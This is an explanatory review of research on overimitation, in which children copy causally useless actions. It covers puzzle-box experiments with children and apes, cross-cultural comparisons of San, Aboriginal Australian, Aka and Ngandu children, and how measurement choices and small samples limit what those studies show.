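# Overimitation and Norm Learning Across Cultures

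## What is overimitation, and how is it tested?

Overimitation is copying actions even though the copier can see that they don't help achieve the goal. Suppose an adult taps the sides of a clear plastic box, then opens its door and takes out a sticker. A child can see that the taps don't affect the door, but will often tap the sides too before opening it. Children in Western countries do this readily from about the age of three. Adults do it as well, but other great apes seem not to. Psychologists are interested in overimitation because much of human culture, from greetings to religious ritual, consists of actions with no visible physical effect, which a newcomer would find hard to work out alone.

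### The opaque box and the clear box

The research began with a comparison between children and chimpanzees. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two plastic boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. Each had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. The reward lay at the bottom of a tube that ran in from the front hole. A demonstrator hit the bolt with a metal rod, removed it and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it struck a barrier. The demonstrator then opened the front door and pulled out the reward with the same rod. Only with the transparent box could observers see the barrier and tell that the actions on the top hole were useless.

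Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda worked with both boxes, half starting with the opaque one. Horner and Whiten measured the share of each animal's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. Among the chimpanzees that started with the opaque box, the median share was 59 per cent with that box and then 6 per cent with the clear one. Those that started with the clear box had a median of zero with it, and they mostly kept ignoring the top hole when given the opaque box, apparently because they had already learned how the box worked. Two further tests made it more likely that the chimpanzees understood the barrier's effect. They usually picked a rake that could touch the food over one that could not, and a rake with an unobstructed path to the food over one blocked by a transparent panel.

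The sixteen children, three- and four-year-olds from nurseries in Scotland, did not make this switch. Their median scores ranged from 71 to 80 per cent, whichever box they had and whichever came first. A child who put the rod once into each hole would score 50 per cent, so the typical child poked the useless hole between two and four times as often as the useful one.

Horner and Whiten worried that children might copy just to be obliging, because children in a pilot study told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main study, the experimenter therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a half-hidden camera kept running. This makes it less likely that the children were performing for a watching adult, but a child who believes the game is about copying could still play it alone.

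Only the clear box tests overimitation. Copying every action on an opaque box is sensible because, as far as the child knows, the rod might be releasing a catch inside. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, excludes such cases because the copier is learning what an object does. Oddly, the Scottish children had better information with the clear box but did not use it.

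The term "overimitation" came two years later, in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007). One complaint is that "over" suggests that children add something to what they saw, when they actually reproduce it very precisely. Critics have proposed "indiscriminate imitation" and "blanket copying" instead. Hoehl and colleagues concede that the label can mislead but keep it because scores of papers already use it, and they take "over" to mean more than the goal requires. "Indiscriminate" would arguably be worse, because the amount of copying varies so much with the task and the setting.

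### Some terms, and two lookalikes

Imitation means copying the form of another's actions. Emulation means achieving the same outcome without copying the actions. The chimpanzees with the clear box emulated, getting the food without copying the actions on the bolt. Some researchers define imitation more narrowly. Heyes, in *Imitation*, reserves the word for copying how parts of the body move relative to one another, and classes copying the movements of objects as emulation. On her definition, a child who puts a rod into a hole may not be imitating.

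An irrelevant action is a demonstrated action with no causal effect on the goal, so whether an action counts as irrelevant depends on what one takes the goal to be. Tapping a box is irrelevant to getting a sticker out of it, but relevant to doing the task the way the adult does. The experimenter assumes that the goal is to get the sticker, but the child may have a different goal.

A norm is a shared standard of what one ought to do, so breaking it counts as a mistake or a wrong. Seeing an action as normative goes beyond copying it, because it means thinking that everyone ought to perform the action, not only the person who showed it and the person who copied it (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018). A convention is a norm whose content is arbitrary. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided that everyone does the same. Irrelevant actions on a puzzle box resemble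 conventions because nothing about how the box works requires them, and Horner and Whiten suggested that children might be more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. But tapping the box does not show that a child grasps a norm, because the child may think the taps do something, or may like the adult or the tapping.

Overimitation is easy to confuse with copying an inefficient method that works, as when a child copies an adult who uses a stick to flip a switch that a finger could flip more easily. Without the stick, the child would need another way to flip the switch, but leaving out the taps on the puzzle box changes nothing. Hoehl and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of copying and use "faithful imitation" as the umbrella term, though they note that children who do a lot of one tend to do a lot of the other. Some experimenters have combined both kinds into a single score,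 which makes their results hard to compare with those from puzzle-box studies.

"Rational imitation" is different again. The name comes from a 2002 study by György Gergely and his colleagues, in which 14-month-old infants saw an adult operate an apparatus with her head. The infants tended not to copy this when the adult's hands were occupied, which gave her an evident reason to use her head. Using the head did work the apparatus, so the action was not irrelevant. The finding shows that children much younger than Horner and Whiten's already take account of why someone acts as they do, which makes the older children's behaviour with the clear box more puzzling.

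### A test, step by step

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, ran a typical version of the test in the Central African Republic with the Aka, who are forest hunter-gatherers, and the Ngandu, their farming neighbours. They used a transparent box, about 15 centimetres across, with a piece of bubble gum inside.

The child sits beside an adult from his or her own community, with the box between them. The adult says "Watch me" and performs six actions:

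1. tap the right side of the box (irrelevant)
2. tap the left side (irrelevant)
3. slide open the top door (irrelevant)
4. tap the barrier inside the top door with the tool (irrelevant)
5. open the front door (relevant)
6. take out the reward (relevant)

The adult does this three times, reloading the box out of the child's sight after each. Then the adult puts the box and the tool in front of the child, says "Your turn", and does nothing further. The child has a minute to start and two minutes to get the gum out.

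About a third of participants see no demonstration and are given the box and asked, "Can you find the treat?" This no-demonstration control shows how often people perform the irrelevant actions unprompted. Children prod unfamiliar objects, and they may slide the top door just because it moves. The rate depends a good deal on the object. *The hidden structure of overimitation* reports that few of the 62 children who opened three different puzzle objects without a demonstration worked the irrelevant parts. Even so, a demonstration multiplied the odds of a child working the irrelevant part by 147 on one object and by only 5 on another. Horner and Whiten had no such control group. Instead, they showed half their participants one way of removing the bolt and door and the other half a different way, to see whether each copied the version they had watched.

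Finally, a coder lists from the video which of the six actions the participant performed and in what order. A second coder who does not know the hypothesis recodes some of the trials. In Berl and Hewlett's study, the second coder recoded about a quarter of the trials and agreed with the first on 81 per cent of the actions.

Laboratories differ on nearly every step. The demonstration may be live or on video, and given once or several times, and in some laboratories the adult leaves the room. Small differences can affect whether children copy. Horner and Whiten point out that in an earlier experiment where three-year-olds left out the irrelevant actions, the demonstrator had said "Oops" after each one and had demonstrated only once. Hoehl and colleagues worry more generally that a child who knows that this is a special event with a friendly adult may try harder to copy than at home.

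Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested for overimitation outside the laboratory. They disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as an ordinary visitor, open it using some irrelevant actions. The visitors who watched were not being taught and did not know they were in an experiment. Most of the children and most of the adults copied every irrelevant action. Overimitation therefore does not depend on a laboratory setting, though the laboratory may increase its rate.

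### Three scores for one performance

Berl and Hewlett turned each list of actions into three numbers.

- The irrelevant imitation score divides the insertions into the useless top hole by all insertions, top and front. It is the same measure that Horner and Whiten used.
- The irrelevancy quotient divides all irrelevant actions by all coded actions, relevant and irrelevant.
- The fidelity quotient takes the longest unbroken run of actions that follows the demonstrated order and divides its length by six, the length of the demonstration.

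A child who copies every action once, in order, makes one insertion at the top and one at the front, so the irrelevant imitation score is 1/2, or 0.5. Four of the six actions are irrelevant, so irrelevancy is 4/6, or 0.67, and fidelity is 6/6, or 1. A child who just opens the front door and takes the gum scores 0 for irrelevant imitation and 0 for irrelevancy, but 2/6, or 0.33, for fidelity, because those two necessary actions are part of the demonstration and are in the right order.

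Two further children, worked out with the same formulas, show where the scores part company.

| What the child does | Irrelevant imitation | Irrelevancy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six actions in order | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Opens the front door, takes the reward | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taps both sides, opens the front door, takes the reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Slides the top door, taps the barrier three times, opens the front door, takes the reward | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

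The child in the third row copied two useless taps but has the same result as the efficient child on two of the three scores. The child in the last row skipped the side taps but overdid the top-hole action, and so scores higher on irrelevant imitation than the child who copied perfectly. Berl and Hewlett, like many other researchers, also used a cruder rule. It classes anyone who performs at least one of the demonstrated irrelevant actions as an imitator, and anyone who gets the reward without them as an emulator. This rule puts three of these four children in the same category, imitators, despite the differences in what they did.

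The choice of measure can change the result. When Berl and Hewlett compared Aka with Ngandu children, the difference was statistically significant on the irrelevant imitation score but not on irrelevancy, fidelity or a plain count of irrelevant actions. Someone who had recorded only the count would have reported no clear difference between the two groups. The comparison with the control also depended on the measure. People who had seen the demonstration performed more irrelevant actions than people who had not, and followed its order more closely, but the two proportional scores did not differ clearly between the groups. Someone exploring an unfamiliar box may well poke the wrong hole as often as the right one, which looks like copying when scored as a proportion. The comparison was also weak because only 13 of the 22 people in the control touched the box.

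A claim that one group overimitates more than another therefore needs the name of the measure attached, and preferably agreement between several measures.

### From toddlers to adults

In Western samples, overimitation appears between 18 months and three years and then grows. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) give the same ages in a summary in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*. Berl and Hewlett assembled figures from earlier experiments in British nurseries and toddler groups that show how sharp the change can be. Those experiments classed each child by dominant approach, so a child counted as an emulator may still have occasionally copied an irrelevant action. Emulators made up 67 per cent of children aged about two and 50 per cent of those aged two and a half. There were none in the groups aged about three and a half and about five and a half.

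Overimitation continues to increase during the school years. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar, easily understood objects and found that the older children copied more. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, report that adults reproduce irrelevant tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, and remark that this is harder to explain. Young children have so much to learn that it might be sensible for them to copy actions before understanding them, but adults have less reason to do so. Overimitation is probably not caused simply by a failure to understand how the objects work, because that understanding improves over the same years in which copying increases. The pattern in adolescence is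 less certain, since Berl and Hewlett (2015) knew of no studies of that age group.

### Do other apes do it?

In the 2005 experiment, chimpanzees seemed to copy the demonstrated actions until a transparent box let them see better, which can make them look more sensible than children. Tennie (2010) doubts that they were copying actions at all. Pushing sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so an animal watching the demonstration may have learned only where to put the stick and supplied the action itself. If so, the chimpanzees had no copied actions to give up when the box became transparent. Horner and Whiten can reply that their chimpanzees also tended to open the front door the way they had seen it opened, by lifting or by sliding. But an animal can reproduce a door's movement without attending to anyone's hands. In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello also found that chimpanzees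 and the other great apes mostly opened a box successfully whether or not they had watched someone do it, and that the demonstrated method did not influence them.

Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?*, tested for overimitation with actions that moved no object. A human demonstrator made two slow hand movements over a small wooden box, for example rubbing the lid with the back of the hand and then rotating the wrist in the air, before opening the box and handing over the reward. After three demonstrations, each participant received a replica that did not open, so that the usual methods would fail and participants would have every chance to copy. Of 53 children aged three to five in Birmingham, 42 copied at least one gesture. None of the 19 children in the control group, who saw no demonstration, made any of the gestures. None of the 46 bonobos, at a sanctuary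 near Kinshasa, copied anything. They bit, pounded, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them eventually handed it back.

The contrast is stark, and the sample is large for a study of apes. However, the demonstrator was human, though Clay and Tennie point out that chimpanzees have also failed to copy novel actions from other chimpanzees. The adult also stayed in the room, which probably encouraged the children to copy. More importantly, the bonobos copied none of the gestures, so the result gives no reason to think that they identified the useless actions and left them out. They may simply not copy gestures. In that case, the species would still differ greatly, but in imitation generally, which includes overimitation.

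The difference is also not absolute. Heyes accepts reports of imitation in chimpanzees raised by humans from birth, and in animals trained with rewards to match a model's movements. She calls the claims about untrained apes raised by their own mothers highly controversial.

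## Do San, Aboriginal Australian and Western children copy alike?

Nearly all the children described so far grew up in Western countries, where adults often show children how things work. A parent might point to the button on a toy and press it while the child watches. Children raised this way might learn to assume that whatever an adult demonstrates is worth copying, including useless taps. If so, overimitation would be a product of this style of teaching, and children who are rarely taught this way should overimitate less.

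Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, tested this prediction with San children in southern Africa. They cite earlier research on San families in which adults rarely explored objects with their children or gave lessons in using them. A San father, for example, does not teach his son to use a bow and arrow. The son watches him hunt and learns the rest by trial and error. Nielsen and Tomaselli therefore expected San children to overimitate less than children in Brisbane, Australia. (They write "Bushmen", the name that people in these communities use for themselves, and point out that outsiders imposed the name "San".)

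### Brisbane and the Kalahari

Sixteen children from a Brisbane childcare centre took part, along with sixteen San children from Witdraai in South Africa and Ngwatle in Botswana. All were between two and six years old. Each child received three opaque boxes, one at a time, each with a toy inside. Children could open the boxes by hand, but the experimenter did something useless with a tool and then used it to open them.

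- On the blue box, the experimenter moved a stick in three circles over the top, then pressed the stick down on a knob to open a trapdoor.
- On the switch box, the experimenter tapped the top three times with a mallet, then used the mallet to slide a switch that released a hidden catch.
- On the "artificial fruit", a box with a lid held shut by two rods, the experimenter wiped a stick across the top three times and then poked the rods out with it.

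Half the children watched each routine three times, heard "Your turn" and had a minute with the box. The other half received each box with its tool but saw no demonstration. Nielsen and Tomaselli scored the useless action separately from the use of the tool, which worked but was inefficient. Each score ran from 0 to 3, with one point per box.

Children who had seen the demonstration performed the useless action on an average of 2.69 boxes, compared with 0.13 for those who had not, so ordinary fiddling explains almost none of this behavior. Within the demonstration group, the Brisbane children averaged 2.50 boxes and the San children in the Kalahari averaged 2.88. The San children had been expected to copy less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups also used the tool at similar rates, on 2.13 boxes for the Brisbane children and 2.25 for the San children.

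The Brisbane children sat at a table in an office, while the San children sat on the ground outdoors with a familiar member of their community present throughout. Nielsen and Tomaselli find the similar scores more impressive because the settings differed so much. But the settings could also have hidden a difference between the groups. Hoehl and colleagues note that an adult's presence during the child's turn may affect copying, and a watching neighbour might have made the San children more diligent.

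### Children who had already opened the boxes

Another problem is that copying on the opaque boxes is not clearly overimitation in the strict sense, and one of the boxes had a hidden catch.

Nielsen and Tomaselli's second experiment partly solves this problem, although they designed it to test whether children copy useless actions because they are too young to work out which actions matter. They tested 62 San children aged 2 to 13 at Platfontein, a settlement on the outskirts of Kimberley, South Africa. The children belonged to the !Xun and Khwe, who came to South Africa from Angola and Namibia after the South African Border War ended in 1989. Thirty-four children saw the demonstrations straight away. The other 28 first explored all three boxes on their own, then watched the demonstrations and had a second turn.

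While exploring, ten of the 28 children discovered how to open all three boxes by hand, without stroking or tapping them or using a tool. Yet after watching the adult, all ten performed the useless action and used the tool on every box. Their copying is the study's best evidence for overimitation in the strict sense, because they had found out for themselves roughly what a transparent box would have shown them. No Brisbane children did the same procedure, so the experiment does not show whether Western children with that experience would have copied as much.

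The averages from both experiments, out of three boxes, were as follows.

| Children | Useless action | Opened with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, after a demonstration | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| Kalahari, after a demonstration | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| Brisbane and Kalahari combined, no demonstration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Platfontein, after a demonstration | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| Platfontein, exploring before a demonstration | 0.14 | 0.00 |
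| Platfontein, the explorers after a demonstration | 2.75 | 2.75 |

San children might also have copied a foreign visitor out of politeness. To check this, Nielsen and Tomaselli trained three local people and three visitors as demonstrators and assigned half the children to each group. Among the children who saw the demonstration straight away, those who watched a visitor performed the useless action on 2.81 boxes on average, compared with 2.78 for those who watched a local person. Deference to strangers therefore looks like a poor explanation, although the local demonstrators were helping to run a visitor's experiment.

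Older children copied more. After a demonstration, children aged two to five performed the useless action on an average of 2.65 of the three boxes, while every child aged six and over performed it on all three, a statistically significant difference. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Nielsen and Tomaselli describe overimitation as unaffected by the child's age. Their data do support the narrower claim that copying does not fade as children get better at understanding objects. If immaturity were the cause, the older children should have copied less.

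### Taking a technique to a new object

Copying an adult exactly would have limited value if it helped only with the object in the demonstration, because a child who learns to open one jar needs to open others too. In *Where Culture Takes Hold*, Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues (2014) started from this apparent rigidity of overimitation and tested children aged three to six in three societies. One experiment involved 64 San children and 64 urban Australians, and another 19 Aboriginal children and 19 urban Australians. The Aboriginal children came from remote communities, which Berl and Hewlett identify as Yanyuwa and Garrwa groups in Australia's Northern Territory.

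Children in all the communities overimitated at high rates. They also used what they had learned from one object on another, which the paper's subtitle calls "flexible deployment". This covers both techniques and affordances, meaning what an object allows a person to do with it, as a knob allows pulling. For example, a child might watch an adult tap a box with a mallet and then slide its switch, and then receive a different box that also has a switch. A child who had learned that switches of this kind slide, and that a mallet can slide them, could open the new box, whereas memorising only a routine for the first box would not help.

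Children can also transfer irrelevant actions from one object to another. *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour* (Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli, 2022) describes the 2014 result as children adopting irrelevant actions on one apparatus and transferring them to a similar one. It also mentions a related 2019 experiment by Flynn and colleagues, in which children learned redundant actions on one compartment of a puzzle box, then switched to another compartment that held more rewards but still used the redundant actions.

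So transfer shows that the children learned something more general than a fixed sequence, but it is less clear what they learned. A child who taps a second box may have concluded that tapping helps to open boxes like this, or that tapping is simply how people treat them. Either belief would lead the child to tap the new box.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared learning from others with chances to explore and practise, and concluded that learning from others was powerful. The advantage probably depends on the task. In their 2022 experiment, children who had seen the full demonstration retrieved an average of 2.22 toys over two turns, compared with 1.64 for children who had seen no demonstration, but the difference was not statistically significant.

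### Copying in pairs

The experiments described so far paired one child with one adult, which is closer to a Western lesson than to how many Aboriginal children learn. In the University of Queensland's account of the research, Nielsen says that Western children expect a teaching adult to tell them what to do and which role to take, whereas children in many Indigenous upbringings more often learn with other children.

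In *Imitation, Collaboration, and Their Interaction Among Western and Indigenous Australian Preschool Children*, Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues (2016) therefore looked at what happens when children work together. The children were again three to six years old. One experiment involved 48 Western children, and a second compared 26 Western with 26 Indigenous Australian children. Children overimitated at about the same rate alone or in pairs, even though a partner could have suggested a quicker way or drawn attention away from the adult's routine.

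The Indigenous children did collaborate more than the Western children when the effect of the demonstrated actions was unclear. Nielsen told Medical Xpress (2016) that in the Western pairs, one child typically worked the apparatus from start to finish, with few suggestions from the other. The children from the Northern Territory, he said, worked on different parts of the box at the same time, pointed things out and gave each other directions. A score for irrelevant actions alone would have missed this difference, since two groups can copy the same number of those actions while learning in different ways.

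When the children could tell what the actions did, the Indigenous children who collaborated more also produced more of the unnecessary actions. Nielsen and colleagues found no such correlation among the Western children. The Indigenous children may have treated the whole routine as something to do together, or two busy children may perform more actions of every kind. The sample is also small, since 26 children make at most 13 pairs. A significant correlation in one small group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, which would require comparing the two correlations directly.

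### How much a non-significant difference can show

*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of research on forager children, describes Nielsen's studies as finding that hunter-gatherer children overimitated "at the same frequency" as Brisbane children. That is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, which means only that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise fairly often by chance if the groups were really the same. In a small sample, even a large difference can be non-significant.

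In the 2010 comparison between Brisbane and the Kalahari, sixteen children saw a demonstration, eight in each place. The averages correspond to the San children copying 23 of a possible 24 useless actions and the Brisbane children copying 20. Nielsen and Tomaselli report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.64, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.5 at least a medium-sized effect. The study that launched the claim of similarity therefore observed a medium-sized difference, with the San children copying more.

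The uncertainty around that figure is large. For two groups of eight, the standard error of *d* is roughly

√(1/8 + 1/8 + 0.64²/32) ≈ 0.51

and the 95 per cent interval is therefore 0.64 ± 1.96 × 0.51, or about −0.4 to 1.6. The data are compatible with San children copying somewhat less than Brisbane children, with no difference, and with San children copying far more. A comparison this small has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is enormous by the standards of psychology.

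However, the original prediction was that San children would copy *less*, and the experiment is stronger evidence against that than it is for equal copying. The interval runs from San children copying on about a quarter of a box fewer to one box more, so a large shortfall is hard to reconcile with the data. These intervals are rough because the usual formulas assume that scores spread evenly around the average, and here most of the children had the top score.

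Twelve of the sixteen children performed the useless action on all three boxes, the highest possible score, so the test might not reveal a difference even if children in one community were much keener to copy than children in the other. A better test would leave room for scores to vary, for example by adding more useless actions or making them more tedious to perform.

The 2022 experiment avoids part of this problem by counting repetitions. Nielsen and colleagues analysed results from 48 children in Brisbane and 39 San children, all aged three to six. The apparatus had two compartments and a sliding rod that unlocked one lid as it locked the other. In one condition, the experimenter tapped a wooden cube on a lid three times, used a stick and the cube to push the rod across, and opened the unlocked side. The experimenter then put one toy in that side and two in the other, so a child who copied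 faithfully would get fewer toys. Over two turns, the San children who had seen this tapped the cube 5.14 times on average and the Western children 5.82 times, close to the six taps the researchers say were demonstrated. San children who had not seen the tapping never did it. Children could tap many more than six times, and the researchers left out one Western child who tapped the cube 57 times on the first turn and 62 times on the second.

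The two averages are close, but children varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 4.7 taps. Judging from the averages, the comparison included 14 San and 17 Western children. With samples of that size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about three more taps by the San children to about four more by the Western children. Either difference would be large, since the demonstration contained only six taps.

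In 2010, the researchers expected San children to copy less because San adults do little teaching. In 2022, they tentatively expected San children to copy more, because children from poorer backgrounds had been more cautious about risk in economic games. Neither predicted difference appeared, but both comparisons included too few children to detect a moderate difference in either direction.

To show that two groups are alike, a researcher must first decide what difference would be too small to matter, then test enough children to rule out anything larger. If the limit were half a standard deviation, a study would need about 70 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, assuming that the groups really were the same. The 2014 study by Nielsen and colleagues comes closest, with 64 San children and 64 urban Australians, although the relevant sample size is the number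 who saw the same demonstration before their turn. Its comparison of 19 Aboriginal with 19 urban Australian children could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

Together, the repeated results are some evidence that the groups copy alike. The San children scored slightly higher than the comparison children in 2010 and slightly lower in 2022, as one would expect if any true difference were small. But Nielsen led all four studies, and the comparison children were always urban Australians. Something his laboratory routinely does, such as how the demonstrator behaves, could encourage copying and bring every group close to the maximum score.

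There is far stronger evidence that San children overimitate than that they do so at the same rate as Western children. In Platfontein, the same children's average rose from 0.14 boxes before the demonstration to 2.75 after it, which is too large a change to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

### Contact with Western society

Berl and Hewlett argue that the San and Aboriginal communities in these studies no longer live as hunter-gatherers and have dealt with Western society for generations, an objection that larger samples would not answer. They write that the San have been continuously exposed to Western ideas, values and technology for many decades, and they quote the anthropologist Steven Robins, who described the ‡Khomani San as "a group of superexploited and hypermarginalized ex-farm workers". Aboriginal Australians have a similarly intense history of contact and conflict. If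 Western schooling or child-rearing produces overimitation, these children may have acquired it the same way as the children in Brisbane.

Nielsen and Tomaselli described the San children as recent descendants of hunter-gatherers and the first generation not fully brought up to hunt, not as untouched by the outside world. A 2022 study by Nielsen and colleagues gives more detail, which supports much of the objection. None of the three San communities in that study lives by hunting and gathering. Platfontein has concrete houses with access to electricity, which few families can afford to use, and the children there play with blocks and dolls at their crèches. The ‡Khomani settlements in the Kalahari have no electricity or sanitation, but they do have crèches and schools with commercial books and toys. The researchers recruited the Platfontein children from crèches and kindergartens, and most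 of their Kalahari sites were kindergartens and schools. Attendance is irregular in both places, but these are the settings where a San child is most likely to see an adult deliberately demonstrate something with an object.

The researchers can reply that their prediction was about teaching, not isolation. A family may own a mobile phone and still expect children to learn by watching. If San parents teach as little as earlier research suggests, the high rates of copying still count against the idea that overimitation comes from instruction by parents. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on older descriptions of San life. Nielsen and Tomaselli did not measure how much teaching the children they tested received, at home or elsewhere, so their San group could include both children with several years of school and children with none. Copying increased with age, as it did among Western children,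 but older children have also had more time to go to school, so the increase does not show whether teaching plays a role.

Their 2016 study provides a better reply for the Aboriginal children, who collaborated in ways that the Western children did not. Contact had therefore not made the two groups learn alike in every respect. Anyone who thinks contact explains the similar copying has to explain how it changed the children's response to demonstrations without making them collaborate like Western children. Schools could have this effect, since they expose children to adults who demonstrate things but may not change how children play together. Still, "Western contact" is too broad an explanation until someone specifies which experiences matter and measures them.

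Comparing San communities with more and less schooling could help show whether schooling affects how much children copy. Berl and Hewlett instead studied the Aka and Ngandu, who had limited Western influence, and found that Aka children copied much less than children in earlier studies.

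## Where do children copy less, and is the tendency universal?

The Aka live in the rainforest of the Congo Basin, in camps of 25 to 35 people that move several times a year, and they still depend on hunting and gathering. Their neighbours, the Ngandu, live in villages of 50 to 200 people and grow manioc, corn, plantains and peanuts, some of which they trade to the Aka for meat. The two peoples speak closely related languages and are in daily contact. The Ngandu have had a primary school for at least 40 years, but none of the Aka in Berl and Hewlett's study had attended school.

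Berl and Hewlett expected both groups of children to overimitate, because children everywhere else had done so. They recruited 28 Aka children and 29 Ngandu children, all aged four to seven, and 14 Aka adults. Political unrest in the Central African Republic prevented them from testing Ngandu adults. About two thirds of each group watched a man from their own community open the transparent box. Both demonstrators were in their late thirties and had worked for Hewlett before. The participants knew them but were not close relatives.

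### What the Aka children did

Most of the Aka children who got the gum went straight for the front door. In the table, "emulators" are children who got the gum without performing any of the useless actions they had seen.

| Group | Got the gum | Emulated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aka children | 15 of 19 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 32–84% |
| Ngandu children | 13 of 20 | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2–45% |
| Aka adults | 10 of 10 | 11% | 0–48% |
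| British children aged about five and a half | – | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0–21% |

The British figures come from an earlier experiment whose researchers classed each child by what he or she mostly did. This difference in scoring can't explain the gap, because under the British rule some of the Aka imitators might have been classed as emulators, while all nine emulators would have stayed emulators.

The figure of 11 per cent for adults is probably based on nine people, although the text of the paper says ten adults got the gum. One emulator in ten would be 10 per cent, while one in nine fits the percentage, the interval and the p-value of .033 that Berl and Hewlett give for the comparison with Aka children. This hardly affects the conclusion, since only one adult emulated in either case.

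A more serious gap in the table is that seven of the 20 Ngandu children, about a third of the sample, never got the gum, and the percentages don't show how they approached the box. If all seven had been trying to emulate, the two groups would look much more alike, though there is no particular reason to think they were.

The control groups, who handled the box without having seen a demonstration, included only four Aka children, six Ngandu children and three Aka adults. Whiten and colleagues had 121 people in their control group at Edinburgh Zoo. Eighteen of them performed at least part of the useless sequence, compared with 84 of the 100 visitors who had watched someone do it. Six Ngandu children are too few to show how often Ngandu children would tap or poke such a box without a demonstration. However, Berl and Hewlett report that few of the useless actions in the control groups matched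 the demonstrated ones, which makes it more likely that the participants who saw the demonstration were copying. Frequent tapping and poking also could not explain why the Aka emulators left the useless actions out.

Each useless action added only about four seconds to the time a participant spent on the box, and emulators finished about 17 seconds sooner than imitators. The Aka children who left out the taps were therefore being efficient, not failing at the task. Berl and Hewlett point out that the Aka children's rate of emulation resembles that of British two-year-olds, but this doesn't mean that they were behind in their development.

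### Why might Aka children copy less?

Berl and Hewlett suggest that Aka values might matter. The Aka strongly value equal respect for everyone, each person's freedom to do as they wish, and sharing. A child brought up this way may see an adult's method of opening a box as just one person's method. But Aka adults hold the same values and nearly all of them copied, so for values alone to explain why the children copied less, they would have to affect children but not adults.

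The demonstrator's status might also matter. Berl and Hewlett first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, declined to take part out of deference to him. They then used an Aka man, whom the children may have regarded as an equal. Ngandu children learn to respect elders, so they may have felt more obliged to follow the man who demonstrated to them. In Western studies, too, children copy less from demonstrators of their own age or younger, but status may not be the reason. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* (2012) raises the possibility that the serious manner in which an adult first shows the actions encourages children to copy the adult but not one another. A direct test of status would have Aka children watch both Aka and Ngandu demonstrators, but it would be hard to arrange because many children declined to take part with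 the Ngandu man in the original study.

Another possible explanation is the kind of objects children grow up with. Many Western toys have hidden mechanisms, such as a button that plays a song, so it makes sense for children to copy everything. If most of the things Aka children handle have visible workings, it makes more sense for them to copy only the actions that matter. This would also explain the adults' behavior, because Berl and Hewlett expect people in small-scale societies to encounter more tools and rituals with hidden workings as they get older. But they did not measure how often Aka children or adults handle such things, and they doubt that the explanation would hold across all non-Western societies.

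Berl and Hewlett think education may be the most powerful explanation, which revives the idea that Western teaching makes children copy. The Aka do some teaching, but their children learn mostly by watching and joining in. Many Ngandu adults have been to school, and many Ngandu children have older siblings who go, so they could pick up school-like habits at home. However, the Aka adults had never been to school either, and they copied more than anyone else in the study. Overimitation therefore does not require schooling, though schooling might make it appear earlier. Comparing Ngandu children who attend school with those who do not would be a better test than comparing two peoples who differ in so many ways.

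The task may have been harder for some children than for others. An observer can't tell a child who forgets the taps and opens the front door from one who decides that the taps are pointless. Berl and Hewlett showed the sequence three times, which should have helped, but six actions are still a lot to remember for a four-year-old who has never taken part in anything like an experiment. The prize might also matter. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, warn that how much children value a reward can affect their motivation and what they take the goal to be. If bubble gum was a rare treat for the Aka children, they may have been in more of a hurry to get it.

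The difference between Aka and Ngandu children could also be due to chance. Its p-value is .024, but if one of the nine Aka emulators had tapped the side of the box once, it would have been about .055, above the usual threshold of .05. The statistical evidence for the difference from the British children is much stronger, with a p-value of .003 even after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the British experiment was done in another country with different adults, so that comparison is less useful for identifying the cause.

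None of these explanations has been tested against the others. The adults' results count against any explanation that relies only on a permanent feature of Aka life, and they are the best reason to take seriously Berl and Hewlett's conclusion that overimitation may develop later in some societies. Exactly when it develops is unknown, because age made no clear difference among the children and Berl and Hewlett tested nobody between seven and twenty. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) summarises their study as showing that unschooled children overimitate "only from the age of seven". The study cannot show that, since six of the 15 successful Aka children copied something useless.

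### How much, or whether at all?

In a study published in 2020, Roman Stengelin, Robert Hepach and Daniel Haun compared urban German children with children of the Hai||om, a San people in Namibia who until recently lived by hunting and gathering. They tried to limit the effect of task difficulty by using a procedure that made few demands on attention or memory, so that children would be less likely to leave out an action because they had forgotten it.

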